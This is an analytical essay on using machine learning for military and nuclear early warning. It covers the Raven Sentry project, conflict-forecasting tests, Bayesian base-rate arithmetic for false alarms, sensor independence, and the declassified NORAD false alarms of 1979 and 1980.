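Spahr is a good witness to how the team built and used Raven Sentry, and he admits that its early predictions were hard to understand and occasionally wrong. His evidence for its performance is weaker. He left Kabul three months before the analysts reached the 70 per cent figure, and for the later period he relied on interviews with them and a presentation from the project. The project's supporters had spent months persuading sceptical officials to pay for it, so they had a stake in its success. The figure also dates from the start of full-time operation, so it does not measure how well the system did over the next ten months.

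### Checking the warnings in Afghanistan

The analysts treated Raven Sentry's output as raw reporting and as a reason to look more closely at a particular place. They wrote weekly reports on the centres at greatest risk and compared the forecasts with classified images and intercepted communications. New analysts learned about the system's weaknesses so that they would not accept its results blindly.

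The classified evidence provided an independent check on the model's warnings, because the model used only unclassified data. The team had excluded classified data for practical reasons. Its engineers had no security clearance, it wanted to share the results with Afghan partners, and moving classified files to an unclassified network was too slow. But the coalition had built Raven Sentry because it was losing its other intelligence sources, so there would be less evidence to check warnings against as the withdrawal continued.

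Other conditions helped. With 48 hours' notice, an analyst could request another satellite image or wait for a further report. People had chosen the indicators, and the system highlighted the square where it had found unusual activity, so the analyst knew where to look and roughly what to look for. The system only had to predict whether insurgents would attack one of a known set of buildings, and the team had 18 years of records of an enemy whose behavior often repeated.

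Raven Sentry is a poor counterexample to Grabo's doubts about using computers for strategic warning, because insurgent attacks in Afghanistan were unusually repetitive. Even so, the model needed constant maintenance as its data sources changed, and Spahr expects future enemies to learn how to deceive such systems.

### The 2025 report on strategic warning

In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) considered the much broader problem of predicting wars, coups and other crises. They wrote for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. After reviewing three years of research and interviewing officials, academics and companies, they found no AI system that could predict such events reliably. They divided the existing models into three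 groups.

| What the model predicts | Usual time window | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A country's risk of instability | Years | May add little to what experts already know |
| The outcome of an expected event, such as an election | Weeks to months | Sensitive to changes in the data |
| Where an event will happen | Days to weeks | Works only for small, closely watched areas |

Raven Sentry falls in the last group. Balakrishnan and colleagues cited it as showing AI's advantages, but their source was an article in The Economist, so they provide no new test of its accuracy. They also remarked, about the long-range scores, that few policymakers need a model to learn that Niger is likely to be less stable than Denmark.

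The two main obstacles they identified were a shortage of usable data about rare events and the difficulty of predicting individual decisions. A leader may act on impulse or conceal a plan. No agency would have thought to monitor the fruit seller whose self-immolation in Tunisia set off the Arab Spring. They compared the task to forecasting a forest fire, where one can measure the dry wood and predict the fire's path without knowing when somebody will strike a match. AI models have improved greatly since April 2025, but a better model alone cannot supply missing records or reveal a decision a leader has not yet made.

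The report recommends developing strategic-warning software in three phases:

- In Phase 1, governments would collect data on tens of thousands of conflicts and episodes of instability in a common format. Most existing collections have dozens or hundreds of examples.
- In Phase 2, agencies and companies would build a range of specialised models, and analysts would compare their results with each other and with ordinary intelligence.
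- In Phase 3, a single contractor would combine the data in one large simulation and run it thousands of times to explore how a conflict might begin. Artificial examples would supplement the historical ones.

Phase 3 is the most speculative, since running a simulation thousands of times does not test its assumptions.

For Phase 2, the report advises treating each result as a data point for an analyst, not as finished intelligence, much as the Kabul team did. It adds that these models need not be accurate as long as they provoke thought. This is reasonable if analysts use a model to suggest possibilities to investigate, but not if they count its result as evidence of an attack. Comparing several models also gives little protection against errors with a common cause if they all learned from the same news reports.

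One proposed test is whether a model could have predicted Pearl Harbor or the attacks of 11 September 2001 from the information available beforehand. The developers already know how those cases ended, so they can easily select the right clues. A better test, which Balakrishnan and colleagues propose for Phase 3, would include crises that did not lead to conflict.

### Conflict forecasts tested against events

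Academic researchers have tested their forecasts more extensively, but those forecasts cover months rather than hours or days. Their usual benchmark is VIEWS, a public system that forecasts violence month by month, up to three years ahead. Its grid cells are about 55 kilometres wide at the equator, so each covers roughly 3,000 times the area of a Raven Sentry square.

*The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares a new model's forecasts with those that VIEWS issued before the events, over four six-month periods in 2022 and 2023. The new model used only data from before each period, but its designers knew what had happened since. They chose six months because three months might be too short for a warning system and a year was probably too long for a reliable forecast.

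*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) reports that the HydraNet model had higher average precision than VIEWS on all three types of violence it forecast. Average precision summarises what share of a model's warnings are correct as the threshold for warning changes. HydraNet used only records of past violence, whereas VIEWS also used political and economic data. This suggests that past violence alone provides much of the skill in these forecasts, because fighting tends to continue or spread to places nearby. A surprise attack on a peaceful country would not follow that pattern.

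The usual test periods contain plenty of continuing violence, so a model can earn much of its score by forecasting wars already under way. For example, 77 countries had at least one death from conflict in the 12 months that *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) uses for testing. In *Machine Learning for Intelligence* (2025), a report for the Swiss defence procurement office, Voutaz judged that short-term forecasts were not yet good enough and that current methods had difficulty predicting sudden violence after a long quiet period.

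Drone strikes in Ukraine are a more promising subject because, like missile attacks on Israel, they happen often enough for engineers to check the predictions. NATO and Ukraine have developed a model that forecasts Russian drone attacks near the front from past data, weather and the state of the battle, according to UNN's *Ukraine and NATO created AI to predict UAV attacks*. The model predicts the type of drone, the area and the time window, according to Vivdych (2026) in *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia's front-line drone attacks*. The developers have tested it on real data and prepared it for the Ukrainian army's systems, but UNN gives no accuracy figure.

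### Signs of preparation by a major power

Warning of an attack by a major power is harder to test. In *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity*, Kurtenbach, Manly and Metzinger (2025) looked for signs of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine in public data on 2,544 Russian objects in orbit. They trained a separate model for each object to compress and reconstruct six numbers that describe its orbit, and counted a large reconstruction error as an anomaly. The share of anomalous observations rose from 0.19 per cent between February and August 2021 to 3.01 per cent in the six months before the invasion and 27.83 per cent in the two years after it.

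Some of the increase probably came from how the model was trained. The training data ran until 23 August 2021 and included all of the earlier six months. A model usually reconstructs its own training data better than new data, so anomalies would probably have increased after August even without a coming war. They jumped from 671 in August to 4,297 in September, the first full month of new data. The later rise may reflect wartime activity, but it could also be distribution shift, as orbits gradually moved away from those in the training data.

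Russia had fewer than 200 working satellites at the time, so most of the 2,544 objects probably could not have been used to prepare for anything. One object that stood out was a small educational satellite from a university in Samara. Kurtenbach and colleagues suggest applying the method to military exercises. Another useful check would be to end the training data in an earlier year and see whether anomalies rise in the same way when no invasion follows.

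US Northern Command, which defends North America, has tried a similar approach with activity on the ground. In December 2020, it held a table-top exercise with other commands to develop AI alerts about threatening movements by major powers. After another exercise in July 2021, its commander, General Glen VanHerck, claimed that the technology gave "days of advanced warning", according to Defense One's *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* (2021). He described software that learns the usual number of cars in a car park and alerts operators when it changes, prompting them to examine the site with another sensor.

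Part of this gain came from examining pictures that analysts might otherwise never have opened, which is useful even if the software cannot predict an attack. But a full car park can have many explanations, and VanHerck gave no figures for false alarms or missed events. His procedure did require a second look before anyone acted.

A mistaken alert would have much greater consequences if it led to an attack on an enemy's missiles before launch. Military planners call such action "left of launch", because it comes earlier on a timeline that runs from left to right. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues, based on government documents, contracts and commanders' statements, that AI is entering systems meant to predict a nuclear launch and identify what to disrupt to prevent it. It warns that this could encourage pre-emptive strikes. Preparations for a missile test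 or exercise can look much like those for an attack, and a successful strike would remove the chance to find out which had been under way.

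## How likely an alert is to be true when attacks are rare

A warning system can make very few mistakes and still produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are rarer than its mistakes. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) explains this with a medical example from the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson. A disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test for it gives a false positive for 1 per cent of healthy people. If 10,000 people take the test, about 100 healthy people will test positive along with the one who is ill. A positive result therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of being right. People tend to guess a much higher figure because they notice the test's low error rate and ignore the base rate, which is how common the disease is.

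Specialists make this mistake too. The developers who retold Axelsson's example had trained a model to catch intruders who misuse programs already installed on a computer. The model raised far more false alarms than they expected, and they only later traced the problem to the base rate.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the reliability of the alert. The probability that an attack occurs and the system detects it is

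P(attack and alert) = P(attack) × P(alert | attack)

where the vertical bar means "given". In the same way, the probability of a false alarm is

P(no attack and alert) = P(no attack) × P(alert | no attack)

Dividing the top line by the bottom one gives the odds that an alert is true:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × P(alert | attack) / P(alert | no attack)

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more often the alert appears when there is an attack than when there is none.

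The CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, wrote the rule as R = P × L, where P is the prior odds, L is the likelihood ratio and R is the revised odds. He also described tests of it for strategic warning. In one of his examples, foreign troops move to a border, and an analyst judges this twice as likely if war is imminent as if it is not. L is therefore 2, and prior odds of 1 to 10 become 2 to 10. In the tests, analysts supplied only L for each new piece of evidence, and a computer updated the odds. Zlotnick cited research suggesting that people are better at judging single pieces of evidence than at combining them.

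For a sensor, L is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Engineers can try to measure it, but the prior odds of an attack remain a matter of judgement.

### One alert in a quiet year

Suppose a system checks for an attack once a minute, or 525,600 times a year. Each check has a one-in-a-million chance of raising a false alarm. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and the chance of an attack during the year is 1 per cent. These are invented round figures. On average, the system produces this many alerts a year:

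false alarms = 525,600 × 0.000001 = 0.526

true alerts = 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099

The share of alerts that are true is 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.526), or about 1.8 per cent. A thousand such years would produce about 526 false alarms and ten true alerts.

The alert is still very strong evidence. Before it, the odds of an attack in that minute were about 1 to 53 million. The alert multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio of 990,000, raising them to about 1 to 53.

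The share of alerts that are true depends heavily on the assumed chance of an attack. If that chance is 0.1 per cent a year, 0.2 per cent of alerts would be true, and if it is 10 per cent a year, 16 per cent would be. Nobody has the data to choose between these two assumptions for nuclear war. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* describes such probabilities as "fuzzy" because there may be so little evidence for them.

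The term "false-alarm rate" causes further confusion. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, reviewed research on software that detects intruders in computer networks and found several conflicting formulas under that name. Some researchers divide false alarms by all the checks made when there was no attack, which gives 0.0001 per cent for the system above, while others divide them by all alerts, which gives 98 per cent. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* describes a similar gap between developers, who look at how well a system detects threats, and operators, who care how many of its alerts are true.

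### What a crisis changes

If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 per cent on a single day, the system's 1,440 checks that day produce, on average, 0.00144 false alarms and, as before, 0.0099 true alerts. About 87 per cent of alerts are then true, although the sensor and its software have not changed.

But a crisis also changes what the sensor observes. Both sides may move aircraft, hold exercises or test missiles, and some of this activity could resemble an attack. If such activity makes false alarms ten times as common, the share of true alerts falls to about 41 per cent. If it made them 365 times as common, an alert in the crisis would be no more likely to be true than one in the quiet year.

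Zlotnick noticed a related problem with indicators. By the time troops move to the border, threats and military alerts may already have convinced the analyst that the larger country is putting extreme pressure on its neighbour. Troop movements are then almost as likely if the larger country is bluffing as if it plans to invade, so L is close to 1 and the odds hardly change, even though the movements look like obvious evidence after an invasion.

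### Where to set the threshold

No threshold eliminates both false alarms and missed attacks, because some harmless events score high and some attacks score low. The table shows how moving the threshold might reduce one kind of error and increase the other in the yearly case. The error rates for the low and high thresholds are invented.

| Threshold | Attacks missed | False alarms per million checks | Share of alerts that are true |
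|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.2% |
| Middle | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1.8% |
| High | 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 15% |

Even the high threshold leaves most alerts false, and the system now misses one attack in ten.

Setting a system to warn earlier can also produce more false alarms. *Applications of Deep Learning to Nuclear Fusion Research* (2018) describes a neural network that warns when the hot gas in an experimental reactor is about to become unstable and collapse. In a test on 980 runs of the reactor, it gave a false alarm in 10.1 per cent of runs and missed a collapse in 4.4 per cent. Lowering the predicted probability of collapse needed to trigger the alarm made it sound sooner but increased the number of false alarms, and the researchers had hundreds of real outcomes to help them choose a setting.

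The best threshold depends on what each mistake would cost. If p is the probability that an alert is true, acting on it makes sense when the expected cost of ignoring it is greater than the expected cost of acting on a false alarm:

p × cost of a missed attack > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If an alert has a 1.8 per cent chance of being true, it justifies any action whose harm after a false alarm is less than about one fifty-third of the harm from a missed attack. Pointing another sensor at the suspected missile is well within that limit, but launching nuclear weapons is not, because a mistaken launch could start the war that the system exists to warn of. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, likewise argued that the choice of a nuclear response policy depends partly on how reliable the warning information is.

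A low probability of attack can still be worth reporting. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) applied a Bayesian model to the period before Pearl Harbor. The probabilities of the various possible attacks were fairly low, but they thought the estimates might have been valuable to decision-makers because the potential losses were so large.

Countries may also weigh the two mistakes differently. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), American officials worry most about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about missing an attack that could destroy their nuclear forces. A country that is confident it could retaliate after an attack loses less by waiting, so it can set a higher threshold.

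The intruder-detection model's developers recommended accepting more false positives and having analysts sort through them. This can work when analysts have hours to check alerts, but the workload can become enormous. Erbacher considered a network that receives 2.5 terabytes of data a day and a detector that wrongly flags 0.37 per cent of data packets, which would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour. At 12 alerts an hour per analyst, checking them would take nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. That estimate is probably too high for a real security team, which would group related packets into one alert, but even a small fraction of it would be unmanageable. A missile-warning crew has far fewer alerts but only minutes to judge each one. Frequent false alarms can also make operators slower to respond to the next alert.

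### A second sensor and common-cause error

Adding a second kind of sensor, usually a radar that checks a satellite's report, can raise the odds that an alert is true far more than changing the alert threshold can. Suppose the single sensor in the yearly case is a satellite, and operators add a radar that detects 95 per cent of the attacks the satellite detects. They treat an alert as confirmed only if both sensors report an attack. The expected number of true joint alerts is then 0.0099 × 0.95, or about 0.0094 a year.

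The number of false joint alerts depends on how often the radar gives a false alarm when the satellite does. If their errors were completely independent and the radar also had a one-in-a-million false-alarm rate, both would be wrong in the same minute about once in two million years. Real sensors are unlikely to be that independent. Even a few common-cause errors, in which the same fault or signal misleads both sensors, would outnumber such coincidences.

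| Satellite false alarms that the radar repeats | False joint alerts | Share of joint alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | One in 1,900 years | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | One in 19 years | 15% |

In Bayes' rule, the radar's likelihood ratio must be calculated given that the satellite has already raised an alert. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.001, or 950, if the radar repeats one in a thousand of the satellite's false alarms, and 9.5 if it repeats one in ten. An engineer who tested the radar alone and found a false-alarm rate of one in a million would calculate a ratio of 950,000 and greatly overestimate the strength of the radar's confirmation.

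Both sensors can be wrong together in two main ways. Faulty software or hardware that handles both sets of data can corrupt both reports, or the sensors can correctly detect a real object that is not part of a nuclear attack. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* (RAND, 2016) gives the example of a conventional weapon carried by a converted intercontinental missile. Satellite and radar would both detect a real missile, so better sensors would not remove the error.

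American records of false alarms from 1977 to 1983, used in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), give a rough idea of the numbers. When one sensor system showed a sign of attack, operators investigated it in a Missile Display Conference. There were between 43 and 255 of these a year and 999 in all. If another sensor system supported the report, officers held a Threat Assessment Conference, which happened six times. That is about one for every 167 Missile Display Conferences, a ratio between the two rates in the table.

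With that ratio, about 75 per cent of joint alerts would be true in the invented case, but the real system had far more false alarms to begin with. It averaged 143 single-sensor conferences a year, compared with about half a false alarm a year in the example. With a 1 per cent yearly chance of attack and the same detection rates, only about 1 per cent of Threat Assessment Conferences would have concerned a real attack. This estimate is rough because it relies on six events from more than forty years ago. It also assumes that the six came from the same process as the other conferences. That may not hold, because a faulty computer chip or a misplaced training tape can create a false attack without any sensor being wrong. Barrett and colleagues list both among past causes of false warnings.

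Requiring both sensors to confirm an attack raises the share of attacks missed in the yearly case from 1 per cent, with the satellite alone, to about 6 per cent. Confirmation also takes time. Barrett and colleagues assumed that in a crisis, a single-sensor report that operators could not resolve quickly might be enough to involve the president. The higher chance of attack would make the alert more believable, but leaders would lose the second sensor's protection against false alarms.

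Machine learning can weaken that protection without anyone changing the rules. If one model processes both sensors' data, its mistakes may affect both results. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, found that Chinese research emphasises models that combine data from many sensors into one assessment. They warned that operators short of time might rely on a confident combined assessment instead of checking whether two physically different sensors agree. They would see separate algorithms for each type of sensor as a sign that China was keeping the two assessments apart, but they found few such signs in Chinese writings. Much of this is inferred from published research because China keeps its procedures secret.

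### Why the false-alarm rate is hard to prove

All these results depend on a false-alarm rate of one in a million, which a developer would have to demonstrate. If the true rate is p, the chance of completing n independent checks without a false alarm is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If each check independently has a probability p of raising a false alarm, the chance of no false alarms in n checks is about e^(−np), which falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. To show with 95 per cent confidence that p is no more than one in a million, the developer therefore needs about three million checks without a false alarm. At one check a minute, that takes 5.7 years.

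A system whose false-alarm rate was exactly one in a million would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing this test. If it raised one false alarm during the trial, the developer would need about 4.7 million checks for the same confidence, which would take nine years. The checks also have to be independent. Sunlight on a cloud may last for twenty minutes, and twenty checks of the same cloud provide little more information than one. After a major change to the software or satellites, the developer would have to start again, at least in part, because the old record describes a different system.

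The detection rate is even harder to prove. To show that a system misses no more than 1 per cent of attacks, a developer would need to test it on about 300 attacks without a miss, and there are no real attacks on which to test a nuclear warning system.

Barrett and colleagues had a similar problem when they estimated how often a false alarm would reach the highest level of alert, because that had effectively never happened. They started by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusted for the record. After n cases without the event, this method gives an average estimate of 1 / (n + 2), which is one in eight after six cases. The estimate depends more on the starting assumption than on the warning system. Oddly, in their model, the estimated danger of each false alarm rises when false alarms are less common, because officials have had fewer chances to show that they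 can handle one safely.

Zlotnick recognised that testing strategic warning on current events avoids hindsight, but that in most such tests nothing happens. Researchers would need a great many tests to include even a few surprises, and a few would not be enough to show which method is better.

### Training data and distribution shift

The shortage of real attacks affects training as well as testing. Horowitz and colleagues wrote that there is "zero actual data" on what would reliably indicate an imminent pre-emptive nuclear attack. They concluded that machine learning could at best flag unusual activity. That activity might be defensive, because a country preparing to strike first can look much like one preparing to retaliate against an attack it expects.

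Data on attacks can be poor even when attacks are frequent. *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) reports that labelled examples of network attacks are so scarce that many papers used the same public dataset. A model that does well on that dataset may not do well on others. Records may also leave out certain attacks. *Challenges in Forecasting Malicious Events from Incomplete Data* (2020) used data from two organisations to show that cyberattacks became harder to predict as security software filtered more of them out of the record. The press reports used to train Raven Sentry also left out some attacks.

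Simulated examples can sometimes make up for the missing real ones. *Threat determination for radiation detection from the Remote Sensing Laboratory* (2019) describes models that learned to recognise threatening radioactive material from simulated measurements and then performed well on real ones. The physics of radiation is well understood, and the researchers had real measurements to check their results. Simulating the heat of a rocket's exhaust is a similar problem, but no physical law determines an enemy's plan for a surprise attack.

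A simulator could run three million checks far faster than a satellite could, but they would prove the false-alarm rate only for the simulated world. If the simulator's designers had not thought of a particular reflection from a cloud, none of the runs would include it.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. One common form is a change in how often attacks occur. Erbacher mentions a test dataset for intrusion detection in which 40 per cent of the examples were attacks. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless events. About 98.5 per cent of its alerts would be true on that dataset, but only about 0.1 per cent would be true on a network where one event in 100,000 is an attack.

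Other shifts change the error rates themselves. A new missile may burn differently from those in the training data, or a crisis may put many unfamiliar aircraft in the air. A fall in the detection rate is especially hard to notice because a missed attack produces no alert. Suppose an intelligence report gives a 1 per cent chance that missiles are already in flight, and the warning system gives no alert. The chance falls to about 0.01 per cent if the system still detects 99 per cent of attacks, but only to about 0.5 per cent if a new weapon has cut detection to 50 per cent.

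### Why a confidence score may not be a probability

A model's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often its alerts are true. For example, nine in ten alerts with a score of 0.9 should be real attacks. A model can be good at ranking events from least to most suspicious without being calibrated.

Even a score that was calibrated in training can be far too high in use. Suppose developers train a model on equal numbers of missile launches and harmless heat sources, and 90 per cent of the events that score 0.9 are launches. A score of 0.9 then corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. If the real ratio is one launch to 1,000 harmless events, the correct odds are

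9 × 1/1,000 = 0.009

which is a probability of about 0.9 per cent. Engineers can make this correction if they know the real ratio and the events otherwise resemble the training data. If a new kind of event appears, they have no reliable number to correct. Horowitz and colleagues add that an enemy can design false data that a neural network will misidentify with high confidence.

Checking calibration requires knowing which alerts turned out to be true. Among 100 alerts with a correctly calibrated score of 0.9, between about 84 and 96 will usually be true, so even 100 outcomes allow only a rough check. The system in the yearly case would take almost two centuries to produce 100 alerts of any score.

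Older software had this problem too. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the automated system reported a missile attack with the "highest" confidence, while the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, put the odds at 50–50. One case is not enough to tell whether either was calibrated in general, but it shows that a label such as "highest" may describe the strength of a signal rather than the probability of an attack, which the operator needs.

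### The case that machine learning reduces both errors

Supporters of machine learning can accept this arithmetic and still argue for using it. Lowering the alert threshold reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. A model that separates missiles from harmless events more clearly would let operators choose a threshold that reduces both kinds of error.

Horowitz and colleagues thought that more advanced automation could reduce false alarms and give leaders more time, though they called many of these benefits speculative. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarises the same argument, but its experiments concern nuclear threats and do not test it. Richter and Tom found several Chinese analysts who expect AI to help distinguish real alarms from false ones. But Chinese opinion is divided, and China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to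 Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* describes a debate about the vulnerabilities of using AI to process early-warning data.

Supporters have in mind results like that of Northrop Grumman's filter, which reportedly removed 80 per cent of false tracks without losing a real one. The same improvement in the yearly case would raise the share of true alerts from 1.8 to 8.6 per cent. For an alert to be as likely true as false, the system could raise only about one false alarm a century, and proving that rate would take about 300 years without a false alarm.

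A filter would help more in combination with a radar, but the independence of the two sensors would still matter more than the filter. If the radar repeats one in ten of the satellite's false alarms, cutting the satellite's false alarms by 80 per cent raises the share of joint alerts that are true from 15 to 47 per cent. Reducing the repeat rate to one in a thousand raises it to 95 per cent without any filter. The filter may also help less than this, because it would probably remove the false alarms that look least like missiles, and the radar may be more likely to repeat the rest.

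To support the claim that machine learning reduces both missed launches and false alarms, developers would need to run the old and new software on the same recordings, excluding any used to train the model. The recordings should contain harmless events in realistic numbers, including space launches, military exercises and periods of tension. The developers would then report both kinds of error at a threshold fixed beforehand, and how often both sensors were wrong together. Israel's air defences face enough missiles to make such a comparison possible within months. For nuclear warning, developers could use years of recordings to check whether false alarms had fallen, and test launches to check whether the system still detected missiles, but they would still have to extrapolate from these results to judge whether it would recognise a real attack.

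## How past false warnings were checked

The best evidence of how people check alerts of a nuclear missile attack comes from false alarms. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 are the most fully documented, because the government has declassified memoranda that officials wrote within days of the alarms. Accounts of the Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Russian one of 1995 rely much more on press reports and later interviews.

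These systems all followed rules that engineers had written, as did the Patriot batteries that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. None of them used machine learning in the present sense. A modern AI model played a part only in the most recent case, an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in 2026.

### The test data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens in Colorado at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command responsible for missile warning, showed a massive Soviet attack. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, reports that the same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Another National Security Archive page puts the number of missiles at 1,400.

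Engineers were testing software on NORAD's computers with a simulated attack when the simulation somehow passed into the live display. The US Space Force describes the test as one planned for an off-line backup system. The false alarm is usually blamed on somebody loading the wrong tape, an explanation the National Security Archive calls a distortion. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes the alarm to a technician and a training tape, and Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* also mentions a "war game" tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

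In *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), William Odom forwarded Secretary of Defense Harold Brown's memorandum explaining the incident to President Carter. Brown wrote that officers had conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. Either delay would have taken up much of the flight time of a missile launched from a submarine near the coast.

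Data from sensors that did not feed through the faulty display showed that the warning was false. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some warning data directly, and within 60 seconds officers there noticed conditions that were impossible in a real mass attack. The infrared satellites were working normally but had detected no launches. The radars were also working but had detected no missiles from submarines, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way.

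Because officers knew the sensors were working, the silence was strong evidence against an attack. If the satellites would miss one attack in 100 and the radars one in 20, and their misses are independent, both systems would miss the same attack only once in 2,000 attacks. Silence from both would therefore cut the odds of an attack to about a two-thousandth of what they were.

The Pentagon's deputy director for operations called a Threat Assessment Conference. The next step would have been a Missile Attack Conference, which includes the president, but the officers already had enough evidence to make it unnecessary.

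Accounts differ on how strongly American forces reacted. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. But the Union of Concerned Scientists says missile crews were on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, and Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says both forces were on full alert. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the commands' reports, but he was defending his own department's system.

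Brown also claimed to have ruled out a repeat by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer without warning those concerned. Four months later, test data twice entered the system as real by other routes, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March 1980, a computer at a new radar site processed a simulated target as real. On 6 March, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. NORAD had told everyone about the second test 72 hours in advance and kept a telephone line open to all users, so they recognised the error at once.

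Moving testing to a separate building was a more lasting remedy. The GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) puts the cost at $16 million.

### The chip failure of June 1980

The next serious alarm came from a computer that should have been reporting that nothing had happened. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, describes the sequence of events on 3 June.

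| Time after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 missiles, then quickly 200 |
| Less than 2 minutes | The command sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 minutes | Its display shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles, and an officer there convenes a conference |
| Shortly afterwards | The Pentagon's display shows 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which have supposedly landed |
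| 32 minutes | The Threat Assessment Conference ends |
| 33 minutes | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

The fault was in a small computer that converted NORAD's warning data into messages for the other command centres. When no missiles were detected, it should have sent only zeros, but it began inserting 2s at random. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip, although Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests.

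The GAO also found two design errors behind the alarm. NORAD constantly tested its communication lines by sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, so one wrong digit could turn a test into a report of an attack. The software had no adequate check that an outgoing message matched the data it came from.

The duty officers could check the computer's totals against independent evidence throughout. The boards that displayed the totals also displayed any signals from the radars and satellites, and there were none. Brown wrote that this made the officers suspect a false alarm from the beginning. *3/6 June False Indications*, a military talking paper, also records no detections by any sensor system. The totals also differed between command centres, and nobody had reported an explosion from the 220 missiles that had supposedly landed.

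NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed an attack. This helped its officers conclude that no attack was under way, but it also kept them from seeing the false messages they were sending to everyone else. NORAD later installed a display of its outgoing messages.

Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines before it knew whether a warning was real, even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because a bomber with its engines running has a better chance of escaping an attack. The crews could shut the engines down, so the command gained time to check the warning without committing itself to a strike.

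Pacific Command went further and launched its airborne command post. Brown said it did so because the Pentagon had called a Threat Assessment Conference. Officers had called the conference to find out whether the alert was true, but Pacific Command took the conference itself as a sign of danger. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated the incident, found that the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, according to The Harvard Crimson's *How likely is accidental nuclear war*.

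Engineers then installed a program to catch the error, but it failed three days later. NORAD was running the computers to find the fault when the 2s reappeared, and Strategic Air Command started its engines again. This time NORAD immediately told the other centres that it had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended after 17 minutes.

A well-known story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, probably dates from the June alarm. His colleague Robert Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, and then 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date fits better because 2,200 resembles the strings of 2s and zeros that the faulty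 computer produced, and because Odom listened to the June conference overnight and described it as "eerie".

### How close the American alarms came to disaster

Brown told Carter that the computer problem was "very serious" but that people would prevent any irreversible action. The GAO testified to Congress in 1985 that the false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Peter Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, argues that claims that war nearly broke out are greatly exaggerated. He advocates land-based missiles, and critics of those missiles cite the false warnings as a reason to take them off high alert.

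The declassified records support Huessy on one important point. Officers did not recommend a nuclear launch in any of these incidents, and each time data from the available sensors contradicted the computer warning within minutes. But the political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, asked what would have happened if a false warning had coincided with a crisis or a Soviet missile test. The satellites would have detected a launch during such a test.

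Soviet missile activity and computer errors came close enough together to make this a reasonable concern. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom's memorandum of 15 March 1980, describes real launches from the Kuril Islands. One missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers held a conference and ended it after five minutes, once they knew the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. If the 2s had appeared on the screens during those five minutes, the sensors would have seemed to support them.

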